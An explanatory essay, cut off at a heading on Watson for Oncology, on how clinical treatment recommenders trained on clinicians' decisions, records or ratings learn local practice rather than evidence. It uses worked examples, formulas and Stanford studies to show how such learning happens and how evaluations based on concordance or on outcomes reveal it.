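# Treatment recommenders trained on clinicians: how they learn local practice instead of evidence, and how evaluation can show it

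## What clinicians choose and what helps patients

A treatment recommender is software that proposes or ranks treatments, or clinical orders such as drugs, blood tests and scans, for a particular patient. Many recommenders learn from doctors' past decisions, from cases that doctors have labelled with a preferred treatment, or from doctors' ratings of the software's own answers. In each case, the software learns what those doctors prefer, which may not be what helps patients most. A system can therefore match those doctors closely and still recommend treatments that lead to fewer recoveries than the alternatives.

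Experts can train a recommender directly, case by case, as cancer specialists in New York did with IBM's Watson for Oncology, or developers can train one on hospital records. Chen, Podchiyska and Altman (2015), in *OrderRex*, used a year of hospital admissions, covering more than 18,000 patients, and likened the result to Netflix's recommender. Wang, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *ClinicNet*, trained a neural network on 57,624 Stanford inpatients from 2008 to 2014 to predict which of 1,639 possible orders a physician would place within the next day. They also compared the network with order sets, which are ready-made lists of orders written by hospital committees. When physicians had used an order set, they went on to place about 32% of the orders the network suggested, compared with 15% of those on the list.

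Hospital records also show what happened to patients afterwards, and some researchers train recommenders to improve those outcomes. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, a 2018 paper on a life-threatening reaction to infection, first trains a model to imitate clinicians, then adjusts it using a patient simulator learned from data. The newest recommenders use language models, which take a written description of a patient and produce a written treatment plan.

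### Trials, guidelines and grades of evidence

Finding out what helps patients takes separate evidence, and the strongest usually comes from a randomised controlled trial. NICE, which writes guidance for the health service in England, defines this as a study in which researchers randomly assign similar people to two or more groups. One group gets the treatment being tested, and another gets an alternative, a dummy treatment or no treatment. The researchers then follow everyone up and compare the groups' results. Because the assignment is random, doctors' reasons for preferring a treatment cannot distort the comparison.

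What a trial estimates is a treatment effect: the difference in some outcome between giving a treatment and withholding it, or giving another. Weisenthal (2025), in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, writes it as

$$\tau = E[Y \mid do(T=1)] - E[Y \mid do(T=0)]$$

where $Y$ is the outcome, $T$ is 1 for treatment and 0 for none, and "do" marks that somebody sets the treatment from outside, as in a trial, instead of watching who happens to get it. This is an average. The effect can differ between old and young patients, say, and then the average is a poor guide for either group.

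A clinical guideline turns such evidence into advice. The Institute of Medicine's *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011) defines guidelines as statements with recommendations meant to optimise care, informed by a systematic review of the evidence and a weighing of benefits and harms. Many guidelines fall short of that. The book cites a study of practice bulletins from the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists in which only 29% of recommendations were based on good and consistent scientific evidence.

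A grade of evidence rates how sure one can be of an estimated effect. The most widely adopted scheme, GRADE, has four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* explains that "high" means a lot of confidence that the true effect is similar to the estimate, and "very low" means that the true effect is probably markedly different. Evidence from trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies starts at low. Raters then lower the grade for faults such as bias or small numbers, and occasionally raise it. The strength of a recommendation is a separate judgement, and the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* allows two values, strong and conditional (or weak). A weak recommendation implies that well-informed people would make different choices, so a hospital's habits can determine the choice of treatment without contradicting any evidence.

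### Two training objectives

Weisenthal's paper uses two formulas to express the gap between what clinicians prefer and what benefits patients. Both concern a policy, a rule that maps a patient's characteristics to a treatment or to a probability for each treatment. The policy is written $\pi(T \mid X)$, where $X$ is the patient's characteristics and $T$ is the treatment. For a decision about statins, which lower cholesterol, $X$ is age, blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking. The behaviour policy, $\pi_0$, is the one the clinicians in the data followed.

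Imitation learning looks for the policy closest to theirs:

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi} KL(\pi, \pi_0)$$

"Arg min" means "the policy that makes the following smallest". KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. Minimising it amounts to choosing the model that makes the recorded decisions most probable, which is roughly what ordinary training on past orders does.

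The treatment problem, Weisenthal's name for what the patient actually needs solved, asks for something else:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{\pi} U(T, X)$$

Here $U$ is the patient's utility, or how good the result is for that patient, taking into account heart attacks, strokes and side effects. $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over patients if clinicians followed $\pi$.

The first formula does not include $U$ or anything else that depends on what happened after the treatment. For a single treatment decision, imitation learning would return exactly the same model if the hospital erased every subsequent recovery, death and side effect from its database. Weisenthal imagines a medical community whose clinicians prescribe statins based on cholesterol levels alone. A model that imitates them learns the cholesterol rule whether or not their patients go on to have heart attacks.

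Wang and colleagues, who developed one such recommender, concede that physicians' decisions are not a true gold standard, because physicians make mistakes, and that a network trained on those decisions learns only to predict them. They considered having experts vet the decisions or taking patients' outcomes into account, but judged both largely infeasible for a dataset the size of theirs.

The second objective is much harder to work with than the first, which uses past orders that are already in a hospital's database. This largely explains the first objective's appeal. Utility differs from patient to patient, because one will accept muscle pain to lower the risk of a stroke and another will not. The average in the formula also concerns what would happen under treatments that many of the patients never received. Estimating this requires either a trial or strong assumptions about records, and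 some of those assumptions cannot be verified with any amount of data. Weisenthal calls a true solution "essentially intractable for most cases".

### A thousand patients

Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 similar patients. Its clinicians give treatment B to 80% of them and treatment A to 20%. The recovery rate is 70% on A and 60% on B, so 140 patients recover on A and 480 on B, for a total of 620.

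A model that learns from these decisions and recommends the most common treatment will always recommend B. It agrees with 80% of the clinicians' decisions, but if everyone followed it, 600 patients would recover. That is 20 fewer than without the model, because the patients who would have received A, the better treatment, now receive B. A model that always recommends A agrees with only 20% of the decisions, but 700 patients would recover if everyone followed it.

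A model that strictly follows the imitation formula would reproduce the 80–20 split. If it drew its recommendations at random in those proportions, it would match the clinicians' own choice in 68% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and 620 patients would recover.

| Model | Agreement with the clinicians | Recoveries per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Always B, the commonest choice | 80% | 600 |
| B or A at random, 80 to 20 | 68% | 620 |
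| Always A | 20% | 700 |

In this example, higher agreement goes with fewer recoveries only because the clinicians mostly choose the worse treatment. If the recovery rates were swapped, so that B cured 70% of patients and A cured 60%, the model that always picks B would still agree with 80% of decisions but would now get 700 recoveries, so a model with 80% agreement could be following either the best or the worst available policy.

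The example also assumes that the patients are alike, so that the ten-point gap is the effect of the treatment. In real records, doctors often choose a treatment for reasons that also affect recovery (confounding by indication), so comparing the raw rates is not enough to identify the better treatment.

### Staying close to usual practice

Between copying clinicians and ignoring them lies a blend. In Weisenthal's version, the policy to choose is the one that makes this quantity largest:

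$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] - \lambda\, d(\pi, \hat{\pi})$$

The term $d$ measures how far the new policy departs from the imitated one, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that departure is penalised. When $\lambda = 0$, the problem reduces to the treatment problem, and as $\lambda$ grows, the solution moves closer to the imitated policy. *Inference for relative sparsity* (2023) calls methods of this type "behavior-constrained" policy optimisation.

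Among the thousand patients, fewer recover as the penalty weight $\lambda$ increases. If a recovery counts as 1, any other outcome counts as 0, and the distance is the KL divergence, the best policy under the penalty gives A with odds of $0.25\,e^{0.1/\lambda}$ to 1. Here 0.25 is the clinicians' own ratio of A to B, and 0.1 is A's advantage in recovery rate. With $\lambda = 1$, about 22% of patients get A and 622 recover. With $\lambda = 0.1$, about 40% get A and 640 recover, and with $\lambda = 0.02$, about 97% get A and 697 recover.

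Penalising a recommender for straying from what clinicians do can still be useful, because clinicians' habits often already reflect evidence, and for many decisions no better source exists. Weisenthal gives the example of statins for young, otherwise healthy people with high cholesterol, on whom good data may be lacking. There is also a statistical reason, which Weisenthal, Thurston and Ertefaie (2022) give in *Relative Sparsity for Medical Decision Problems*: estimates of a new policy's value from old records become unstable, and a penalty for straying from the behaviour policy steadies them. A real developer has only an estimate of A's advantage, which was known exactly in the earlier example, and the penalty limits the damage if that estimate is wrong.

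Clinicians may not follow a recommender's advice. Weisenthal and colleagues observe that a doctor and a patient need a reason to abandon the standard of care, whereas a robot's owner can change its code without explaining why. Their method therefore penalises changes in the weights that a policy gives to patient characteristics, so that the new policy differs from current practice in only a few weights and a developer can identify which ones. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) models clinicians who keep some discretion, so the treatment patients get is likely to be a mixture of the recommended policy and the old one. If the clinicians in the example followed an "always A" recommender for half their patients and carried on as before with the rest, 660 patients would recover, compared with 700 if they always followed it.

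Setting $\lambda$ takes judgement. Weisenthal and colleagues give a formula for it under their own penalty, but someone must first choose the lowest clinically acceptable average result and roughly how many of the policy's weights may differ from current practice. They base the second choice on the stakes. In primary care, a doctor can prescribe a fairly benign blood pressure drug and watch its effect over time, so a policy may depart from usual care in many respects. In intensive care, where blood pressure may affect survival within minutes, they would accept a smaller expected gain to keep the policy closer to established practice. This seems sensible, but the penalty for departing from a habit is the same whether or not evidence supports the habit.

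In Weisenthal's account, chatbots are trained on a similar objective, but it maximises the user's satisfaction with an answer instead of the patient's health. He admits the account is partly a reconstruction, since developers do not always publish the details. A language model first learns to imitate human text, and its developers then tune it towards answers that users like, with a penalty for drifting too far from the imitation. If the people rating the answers came mostly from a community keen on lifestyle remedies, the model would tend to favour diet and exercise over statins, even though the raters' preferences do not change how likely either is to work. Using doctors as raters would likewise teach the model which answers doctors like.

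A language model trained on medical notes has the same problem, because the treatment plan in a note also records what a clinician chose. Weisenthal worries that such a model would use fluent medical vocabulary and sound as if it were weighing evidence without doing so. Developers can instead give a language model evidence directly. *Optimizing Order Sets With a Large Language Model–Powered Multiagent System* describes software that compares every item in a hospital's order sets with external evidence and suggests changes for experts to check, though it reviews these standing lists and does not advise on individual patients.

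### Clinicians, guidelines, outcomes

The two objectives coincide when clinicians already give each kind of patient the treatment with the highest expected utility. An accurate copy of the behaviour policy then recommends the best treatments, even if it was trained without outcome data. In practice, this happens when good evidence exists for a condition and the clinicians who supplied the data followed it. Recorded decisions alone do not show whether this was the case.

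An evaluator therefore has to supply a reference standard, which is whatever the test treats as the right answer. The three main candidates are clinicians' judgment (their most common choice of treatment or a panel's opinion), a published guideline, and patient outcomes, which the evaluator can try to establish. *A Data-Driven Algorithm to Recommend Initial Clinical Workup for Outpatient Specialty Referral* (Ip, Prahalad and colleagues, 2022) used clinicians as the reference, checking a recommender built from medical records for children's hormone clinics against the orders doctors had placed and a survey of specialists. When the reference is clinicians or a guideline, the usual score is concordance, the share of cases in which the recommendation matches the reference. The model that always picks A has 20% concordance with the hospital's clinicians and 100% with a guideline that recommends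 A for such patients. Measured by outcomes, it would produce 80 more recoveries per thousand patients than the hospital's current care.

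## How local practice enters the training data

Doctors in different places often treat similar patients differently. Local practice is the treatment habits of a hospital, region or period where evidence does not dictate the choice. A recommender trained on the resulting records learns these habits too. They distort its advice more when the differences are large and patients' needs do not explain them.

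### Regional differences in care

In 2014, Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, spent nearly twice as much per person in some parts of the United States as in others, after adjusting for local prices. Illness and poverty do not appear to explain the gap. *Regional Variation in Health Care*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes how economists looked for another explanation. They surveyed more than 1,300 primary care doctors and cardiologists in 64 regions, asking how they would treat imaginary patients described in short passages. They also asked patients what care they would want, and compared both sets of answers with Medicare spending.

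Doctors' beliefs about treatment mattered most in explaining the variation. The organisation of medical practices also mattered, while patients' preferences explained relatively little. The economists linked 35% of spending on end-of-life care, and 12% of spending on heart attack patients, to beliefs that clinical evidence does not support. These are associations, so other regional differences could account for part of them. The estimates also changed between versions of the study, from 17% for all US health care in an earlier version to 12% for all Medicare patients in the later one.

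One question in the survey was about stable angina, predictable chest pain on exertion. The Incidental Economist's *Do physician preferences for more intensive treatments drive variation in health care*, a blog post on the earlier version, reports that no guideline called for follow-up visits more than once every four months, but 23% of cardiologists recommended more frequent ones.

Money alone cannot explain the regional pattern, because Medicare's payment rates vary little between areas. NBER suggests that doctors in one area may share beliefs because many trained at the same medical school. If so, the records a developer collects from thousands of doctors in one region may still reflect what a few professors taught.

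Pooling records from several hospitals changes what a model learns, but it does not remove the habits. Suppose the developer leaves out which hospital each patient attended. Imitation learning then moves towards an average of the hospitals' policies:

$$\hat{\pi}(T \mid X) = \sum_s P(s \mid X)\, \pi_s(T \mid X)$$

Here $\pi_s$ is the behaviour policy of hospital $s$, and $P(s \mid X)$ is that hospital's share of the patients with characteristics $X$. If one hospital has 9,000 such patients and gives treatment B to 80% of them, and another has 1,000 and gives B to 20%, the pooled model will assign B a probability of 74%. The larger hospital has more influence on the model because it has more patients, regardless of its patients' outcomes.

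The developer could instead include the hospital as one of the patient's characteristics. The model would then fit the records better by learning each hospital's habits separately, but it would give similar patients different advice depending on their hospital. If the records come from only one hospital, they contain no other policy to compare with its own, so a local custom would not stand out.

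### From counted orders to recommendations

OrderRex, the Stanford recommender from 2015, arranges each hospital stay as a timeline of diagnoses, test results and orders, then counts how many patients had each pair of items close together in time. In *Dynamically Evolving Clinical Practices and Implications for Predicting Medical Decisions*, a 2016 paper using the same approach, Chen, Goldstein and colleagues counted pairs that occurred within 24 hours of each other and used the counts to calculate how strongly each item was associated with every other.

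Suppose that 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients have pneumonia. Doctors order a blood count for 95 of them and for 810 of the other 900 patients. They order azithromycin, an antibiotic, for 60 of the pneumonia patients and 40 of the others. The software can rank these orders in two ways:

- By positive predictive value, which here is the share of pneumonia patients who get the order. The blood count comes first, at 95% to azithromycin's 60%.
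- By how specific the order is to pneumonia. The odds of getting azithromycin are about 32 times higher with pneumonia than without it, while for a blood count they are only about twice as high, so azithromycin comes first.

For the more specific ranking, the Stanford group sorted orders by P-value, which measures how easily chance could produce such a strong association. When a new patient arrives, the software looks up the diagnosis, first orders and first results, and ranks the orders that usually go with them.

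To test their version, Chen, Goldstein and colleagues gave the software the first four hours of each admission and compared its suggestions with what doctors ordered over the next 24 hours. In OrderRex, Chen and colleagues reported precision at ten, the share of the top ten suggestions that doctors ordered. It rose from 33% for a benchmark list of the most common orders to 38% for a recommender that took timing into account, or one extra match in every twenty suggestions. Another of their rankings scored 16%, up from 4%, on a measure that gives more credit for finding uncommon orders.

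These scores measure how well the software predicts what doctors usually do. If doctors order a needless X-ray for 70% of a group of patients, suggesting it counts as correct 70% of the time. If they order a useful drug for only 5%, suggesting it counts as a mistake 95% of the time, so tuning the software for precision will make it rank the drug lower.

In a lay summary, Chen and colleagues in the Stanford group ask whether past practice represents "the wisdom of the crowd or the tyranny of the mob". They argue that the more relevant comparison may be with the status quo, in which doctors rely on their own experience and cannot see what thousands of colleagues did. That is a fair argument for offering the information, but a doctor who reads the list as advice needs to know that its order reflects how often colleagues do something.

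Another common score, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), covers the whole ranked list. It is the probability that the software ranks a randomly chosen order that the doctors placed above a randomly chosen order that they did not. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For example, if the software ranks five orders and the doctors placed the ones it ranked first and fourth, there are six pairs of a placed and an unplaced order. The placed order ranks higher in four of them, so the AUROC is 4/6, or about 0.67.

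AUROC can be high even when the top of the list is mediocre, because most of the more than a thousand possible orders are plainly irrelevant to a given patient. ClinicNet, the later Stanford neural network, had an AUROC of 0.90 on its main test. Its average precision, which gives more weight to the top of the list, was 0.24.

Wang and colleagues, who built ClinicNet, argue that a list with high precision leaves out orders that are not clinically useful, while one with low precision can lead to unnecessary tests and higher costs. This holds only if the doctors' orders were useful, because a list that accurately predicts wasteful orders also has high precision. The same caution applies to *Predicting inpatient clinical order patterns with probabilistic topic models vs conventional order sets*, another Stanford study, which predicted doctors' orders using a method for finding themes in text.

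Choosing which orders to include can build local practice into a recommender before training begins. Wang and colleagues started with 14,914 possible orders and kept only the 1,639 that appeared at least 256 times in their data. These still covered more than 90% of the orders doctors had placed, so the cut is sensible for predicting what doctors will order. But it also meant the software could never recommend a treatment the hospital rarely used, however good the evidence for it.

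Some developers want their software to reflect local habits. Klann, Szolovits and colleagues (2013) built order menus from what they called local physician wisdom. One reason was that, in a study they cite, the medical literature answered only 56% of primary care doctors' routine questions. Other studies had found that doctors value colleagues' advice at least as much as guidelines, and colleagues also know which general advice fits local cases. A local menu may be the best available guide when a question lacks good evidence, but the same counting procedure also builds the menu for questions that have good evidence.

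Counts of doctors' actions can also make software appear to capture more about patients than it does. OrderRex predicted death within 30 days with an AUROC of 0.84, although it was designed to suggest orders. To examine where such accuracy can come from, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, trained models on 42.9 million admissions. The models used demographic details and records of what clinicians had done or charged for, but no test results. With the first day's charges, they predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.89, close to that of published models that used full medical records. The data came from 973 hospitals, so the result is not specific to one institution.

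A doctor who orders troponin, a blood test for heart damage, usually suspects a heart attack already. A model can use the order as a sign of danger without learning anything about the heart. If it then recommends the drugs that usually follow the test, it is repeating what the doctor already planned to do. It will be least useful for a patient whose heart attack nobody has suspected, because the order it relies on will be missing.

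### The doctors who supply the labels

Every doctor who places an order unintentionally supplies labels for a system trained on records. Developers can instead choose experts to train the system, as IBM did when specialists at one New York cancer hospital trained Watson for Oncology. Both methods treat the doctors' opinions as the right answers. If a developer asked the surveyed cardiologists when a patient with stable angina should return, almost a quarter of the labels would specify more frequent visits than any guideline recommends. In a region where most cardiologists favored such frequent visits, the model would learn them as the standard answer.

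A hospital's clinicians also change from year to year. At Stanford's hospital, between 1,709 and 1,917 clinicians placed orders each year from 2009 to 2013. In each year from 2010, between 29% and 41% of them had placed none the year before. Chen, Goldstein and colleagues warn that this turnover, or even a few prominent clinicians, could shift the patterns in a single hospital's data. A new head of cardiology who prefers a particular drug might change the training labels within months, even without new evidence about the drug.

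### The patients a hospital sees

Records also reflect which diseases were common at the time. In 2009, during the H1N1 swine flu pandemic, the orders most strongly linked to pneumonia at Stanford included tests for respiratory viruses, isolation and the antiviral drug oseltamivir. By 2012 the pandemic had passed, and the strongest links were to antibiotics such as azithromycin and ceftriaxone. The doctors may have been right in both years, but a recommender trained on the 2009 records would still have suggested pandemic care in 2012 for patients who probably had bacterial pneumonia.

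Differences between hospitals can have the same effect. An admission for joint pain might be a planned operation, a suspected joint infection or a flare of rheumatoid arthritis, and each needs different care. If a model is trained at a hospital with many planned operations and given only the words "joint pain", it will learn to suggest hip X-rays and preparations for surgery. At a hospital that mostly admits people with infected joints, the same model would put the wrong orders first, even though every decision in its training data was sensible. The remedy is to give the model enough detail to tell these patients apart. Chen, Goldstein and colleagues suggest extracting it from doctors' written notes, because the diagnosis codes in their data were too coarse.

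### Drugs that are stocked, approved or paid for

Doctors can only order what is available. Suppose two drugs for stomach ulcers work equally well and a hospital stocks one of them. Its doctors will prescribe that drug every time, and a model trained on their records will learn to recommend it strongly because of a purchasing contract. If the hospital switches to the other drug, the model will keep recommending the old one until it has been trained on enough new records.

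Laboratory tests can change in the same way. At Stanford, one respiratory virus panel replaced another. The two served much the same purpose for doctors, but software that tallies orders counts them as unrelated items. Part of the apparent change in practice between 2009 and 2012 therefore had little to do with medical judgement.

National drug approval has a larger effect. Metamizole is a common painkiller in Germany and Brazil, but regulators in the United States do not allow its sale because in rare cases it causes a dangerous loss of white blood cells. A model trained on American hospital records would never recommend it, while one trained on German records might recommend it often. Neither set of records would include the regulators' reasons for allowing or banning the drug.

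Insurance also affects what doctors prescribe. If an insurer pays for a new diabetes drug only after an older one has failed, records will show doctors starting with the older one. A model without insurance information will learn this as a medical preference and recommend the older drug even to a patient whose insurer would pay for either. Recording why a doctor chose a drug would help, but an order normally contains the drug and the dose, not the alternatives the doctor could not have prescribed.

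### Habits and the age of the records

For decades, doctors routinely gave oxygen to people with suspected heart attacks. In 2017, a large Swedish trial called DETO2X found that oxygen did not reduce deaths among patients whose blood oxygen was not already low. A recommender trained on earlier records from a hospital with this habit would keep suggesting oxygen for everyone with a suspected heart attack. It would also score well on test patients from the same years, because their doctors gave oxygen too.

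A model that learned one of doctors' prescribing habits would also learn the orders that go with it. In Stanford's 2012 data, admissions for joint pain were strongly linked to intravenous hydromorphone, an opioid, and to several laxatives. Opioids cause constipation, so doctors who order more of them also order more laxatives. In the 2009 data, tests for the cause of the pain were more prominent, though a different mix of patients may explain some of the change.

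Chen, Goldstein and colleagues measured how far practice had moved by ranking the orders for each diagnosis twice, once from 2009 data and once from 2012 data. They compared the two lists with a score called rank-biased overlap:

$$RBO = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} (1-p)\,p^{k-1} A_k$$

Here $A_k$ is the share of the first $k$ orders that the two lists have in common. The number $p$, which they set at 0.98, controls how quickly the weight falls down the list. Identical lists score 1 and lists with nothing in common score 0. Admissions for chemotherapy scored 0.67, since the drugs and nausea treatments had barely changed. Pneumonia scored 0.35 and joint pain 0.29.

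They then trained the software on different years and used it to predict the orders doctors placed in 2013.

| Measure | Trained on 2009 | Trained on 2012 | Trained on 2009–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in the training data | 10,727 | 12,503 | 34,812 |
| AUROC | 0.888 | 0.922 | 0.919 |
| Precision at ten | 29.8% | 36.8% | 35.4% |
| Recall at ten, weighted towards uncommon orders | 2.4% | 13.4% | 12.2% |

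Training on four years of records gave slightly worse predictions than training on 2012 alone, despite almost three times as many patients. In a later analysis, the Stanford group found that older data helped only if they reduced its weight quickly, halving it about every four months, so that a year-old record counted about one-eighth as much as a new one. Even the software trained on 2009 data predicted later orders better than the hospital's own order sets did.

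Recent data help a recommender predict what doctors do now, but they improve its advice only if practice has improved since the older data were recorded. A fashionable but useless treatment would also spread through the records, and a model that favours recent data would recommend it sooner.

Even when practice improves, an imitating model's recommendations change only after doctors do. Suppose a trial shows that A is better than B, and doctors move from B to A at a steady rate over two years. Half of them will have switched after 12 months. A model that recommends the more common treatment in the past year's records will not switch until month 18. If it uses the past four years, it will switch in month 36, a year after the last doctor stopped prescribing B.

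### Learning from every doctor or from the best

Stanford researchers tested learning only from good doctors as a remedy for bad habits in the records. Their results, published in 2018 with Jason Ku Wang as lead author and Jonathan Chen as senior author, favour learning from all doctors.

They used hospital records from 2010 to 2013. For each of 1,822 clinicians, they compared the number of patients who died within 30 days with the number a model predicted from the patients' condition. They classed 397 clinicians as low-mortality and 110 as high-mortality. Stanford's Scope blog quotes Chen as saying they chose this measure because other measures produced much the same ranking of doctors and mortality is hard to game.

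The researchers then assembled three groups of patients: 1,046 seen by low-mortality clinicians, another 1,046 seen by high-mortality clinicians, and 5,230 seen by clinicians overall. They used propensity-score matching, which selects patients with similar recorded characteristics, to make the groups comparable. From each group, the software learned ranked lists of orders for six common reasons for admission, including pneumonia and chest pain.

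They checked the lists against two reference standards: a set of orders drawn from clinical practice guidelines, and the care of patients at the same hospital who had done better than expected.

| Source of the list | AUROC against guidelines, range over six diagnoses | Mean AUROC against patients who did better than expected |
|---|---|---|
| All clinicians | 0.86–0.91 | 0.91 |
| Low-mortality clinicians | 0.79–0.84 | 0.87 |
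| Hospital order sets | 0.65–0.77 | 0.78 |

Given a random order that the guidelines include and a random one that they do not, the list learned from all clinicians ranks the guideline order higher 86% to 91% of the time. That is a strong result for software that had never seen a guideline, and better than the result for the hospital committees' order sets. For these six conditions, copying the hospital's doctors was a reasonable way to recover much of what guidelines recommend, which is evidence against the claim that imitation only spreads bad habits.

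Chen attributes this result to averaging, which dilutes the unusual behaviour of individual doctors. The paper also describes a trade-off between bias and variance. A small group of excellent doctors might have better habits, but the software estimates those habits less reliably because it has fewer patients to learn from. The list from all clinicians drew on five times as many patients as the list from low-mortality clinicians. Some of the all-clinician list's advantage may therefore come from the amount of data, so the comparison cannot show whether the average doctor's orders were as good as those of the best doctors.

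Low mortality is also only a rough measure of how good a doctor's orders are. Hospital patients see many clinicians, and their survival depends on surgery, nursing and luck as well as on orders. If the low-mortality group included many ordinary doctors whose patients happened to do well, the software had little extra skill to learn from them.

The second reference standard has a further weakness. Patients who did better than expected were treated at the same hospital, by doctors with the same drugs and order sets. A list that reproduces the hospital's habits will match their care well, including any part that had nothing to do with their recovery. The guidelines come from outside the hospital, so comparing the list with them is more informative.

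Another Stanford study, *Inpatient Clinical Order Patterns Machine-Learned From Teaching Versus Attending-Only Medical Services* (Wang, Schuler and colleagues, 2018), compared lists of orders learned from two hospital services. On the teaching service, doctors in training worked in teams with an emphasis on education. On the other, fully qualified doctors, called attendings in the United States, worked without trainees. The researchers found some differences in practice, but the top of the two lists was similar, and the learned lists agreed with guideline references.

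Both studies used data from a single academic hospital. They can show that it makes little difference which of that hospital's doctors a recommender learns from, but not whether the hospital as a whole has habits that doctors elsewhere would reject. Every group in the comparison would share any such habits.

### What averaging removes

The case for learning from everybody rests on an old statistical argument. Suppose the best course of an antibiotic for some infection is seven days. Each doctor's usual choice differs from seven by a shared error $b$, which all the doctors make, plus a personal error that varies from doctor to doctor with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the personal errors are independent, the average choice of $n$ doctors has an expected squared error of

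$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Suppose the local medical school taught a ten-day course when seven days was correct, so the shared error is three days, and let $\sigma$ be two days. The expected squared error is 13 for one doctor, 9.04 for the average of 100 doctors, and 9.002 for the average of 1,822. With 1,822 doctors, the personal errors have almost cancelled out, and the average is very close to ten days. Adding more doctors from the same hospital would make the average more precise but leave it about three days too long.

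Choosing the most common treatment works similarly. If each of 11 doctors independently has a 70% chance of picking the better of two treatments, the majority will pick it 92% of the time. If a misleading habit lowers each doctor's chance to 40%, the majority will pick the better treatment only 25% of the time. With 101 such doctors, this falls to about 2%, because a larger group makes the majority more likely to choose whichever treatment each doctor is already more likely to pick.

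Groups of doctors can do well when their opinions are independent. *Making better decisions in groups* describes studies in which independent dermatologists' majority diagnosis of skin cancer was more accurate than the best individual's. The review also warns that a majority decision depends on how reliable the group members' information is. *Harnessing the wisdom of crowds can improve guideline compliance of antibiotic prescribers* simulated groups of three to 19 prescribers by drawing doctors at random from an earlier survey, 10,000 times for each group size and voting rule. In these simulations, pooling could bring prescriptions closer to international guidelines. Each answer came from the survey, so no simulated doctor could defer to a senior colleague.

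Pooling can also make doctors' diagnostic recommendations appropriate more often without making their advice safer. On one online platform, 177 physicians answered questions about 35 cases, and two specialists judged the answers. The specialists rated the pooled diagnostic recommendations appropriate in 69% of cases, compared with 45% for individual physicians. But they considered 54% of the pooled recommendations potentially harmful, compared with 41% of the individual ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

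Doctors in a hospital rarely choose treatments independently. Junior doctors follow their seniors' preferences, and everybody uses the same order sets. *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, a paper on pooling expert opinion, notes that social influence can improve a group's answer, but can also lead the group to dramatically wrong decisions when its most confident members are wrong. Hospital records capture choices already shaped by this influence, so 500 orders for the same drug may reflect far fewer than 500 separate judgements.

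Adding other hospitals helps more than adding other doctors. Split the shared error into a part that all hospitals have in common, $c$, and a local part that varies independently between hospitals with standard deviation $\tau$. With $m$ hospitals of equal size and $n$ doctors in total, the expected squared error becomes

$$c^2 + \frac{\tau^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

With data from one hospital, $m$ is 1 and the local part remains at full size however many doctors work there. With data from 20 hospitals, it falls to a twentieth, provided that they do not all draw their staff from the same few medical schools. The common part, $c$, does not shrink. When the whole profession held a mistaken belief, as with oxygen after heart attacks, a recommender trained on records from every hospital in the country would have learned it.

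### Language models and doctors' ratings

Language models learn medicine mainly from text, so their sources extend beyond any one hospital. But a treatment recommended in thousands of articles from one country and only a few from another will still tend to become the model's default. English-language journals and American guidelines are easy to find online and probably make up a large part of this text. A model trained mostly on American text may warn a German patient against metamizole, or leave it out, when the patient's doctor would consider it an ordinary choice. Evaluators can test for this with cases on which US and other guidelines disagree.

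Text has one advantage over records of orders, because articles often give reasons. A paper reporting a trial contains the number of patients who recovered on each treatment, so a model trained on it has access to that information. But training alone does not make the model give a large trial more weight than a thousand repetitions of the older advice.

Doctors' ratings then add another layer of preference. In a common method, a doctor reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a second program that gives each answer a score $r$. They fit the scores so that the probability of doctors preferring answer $a$ to answer $b$ is

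$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

The developers then tune the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. The score measures how likely the raters are to prefer an answer, whether because they know the trial evidence or because the answer resembles what they prescribe in their own practice.

Tuning can also exaggerate the raters' preferences. Suppose 70% of the raters prefer an answer that recommends treatment B to an otherwise identical one that recommends A. The two answers' scores will then differ by the natural logarithm of 0.7/0.3, or about 0.85. If the model originally recommended the two treatments equally often, and $\lambda$ is again the weight of the penalty for change, the odds of its recommending B after tuning are $e^{0.85/\lambda}$ to 1. With $\lambda = 1$, it recommends B 70%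 of the time, which matches the share of raters who prefer B. With $\lambda = 0.2$, it recommends B about 99% of the time, even though 30% of the raters preferred A.

Some developers use rubrics instead of simple preferences. A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer, each worth a number of points, and an automated grader checks which ones the answer meets. Suppose physicians write a rubric that gives five points for recommending B, three for explaining side effects and two for saying when to seek urgent help. An answer that recommends A and meets the other two criteria gets five points out of ten, while the same answer with B gets all ten. A model trained with this score as its reward will learn to explain side effects, which is useful whatever the treatment. It will also learn to recommend B, and the score doesn't show whether the physicians based that criterion on a trial or on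 custom.

Rubrics make the preference easier to inspect. A reviewer can read the criterion about B, ask for the evidence behind it and delete it if there is none, whereas the reasons behind thousands of pairwise choices are usually lost. Developers can also recruit raters and rubric writers from more countries, which helps in the same way as adding hospitals, though experts often disagree even within one country. But if doctors in one country supply 80% of the ratings, their habits will still largely determine the answer to any question that does not mention where the patient lives.

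## What the Watson for Oncology agreement studies measured

Watson for Oncology was IBM's software for recommending cancer treatments. In 2012 Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York agreed to train it, and by 2018 IBM counted 230 hospitals around the world as users. Doctors in several countries tested it, nearly always by measuring concordance, which is how often its recommendations matched their own treatment decisions. In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, Wu, Aseem and colleagues (2026) reviewed 59 studies of cancer treatment recommenders and found 26 on Watson, more than on any other system. They reported concordance ranging from 23.2% to 95.83%.

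Some of that spread may reflect different versions of the software. Much of it comes from how researchers counted matches, which patients they included and which drugs the local doctors could prescribe.

### Whose judgement Watson learned

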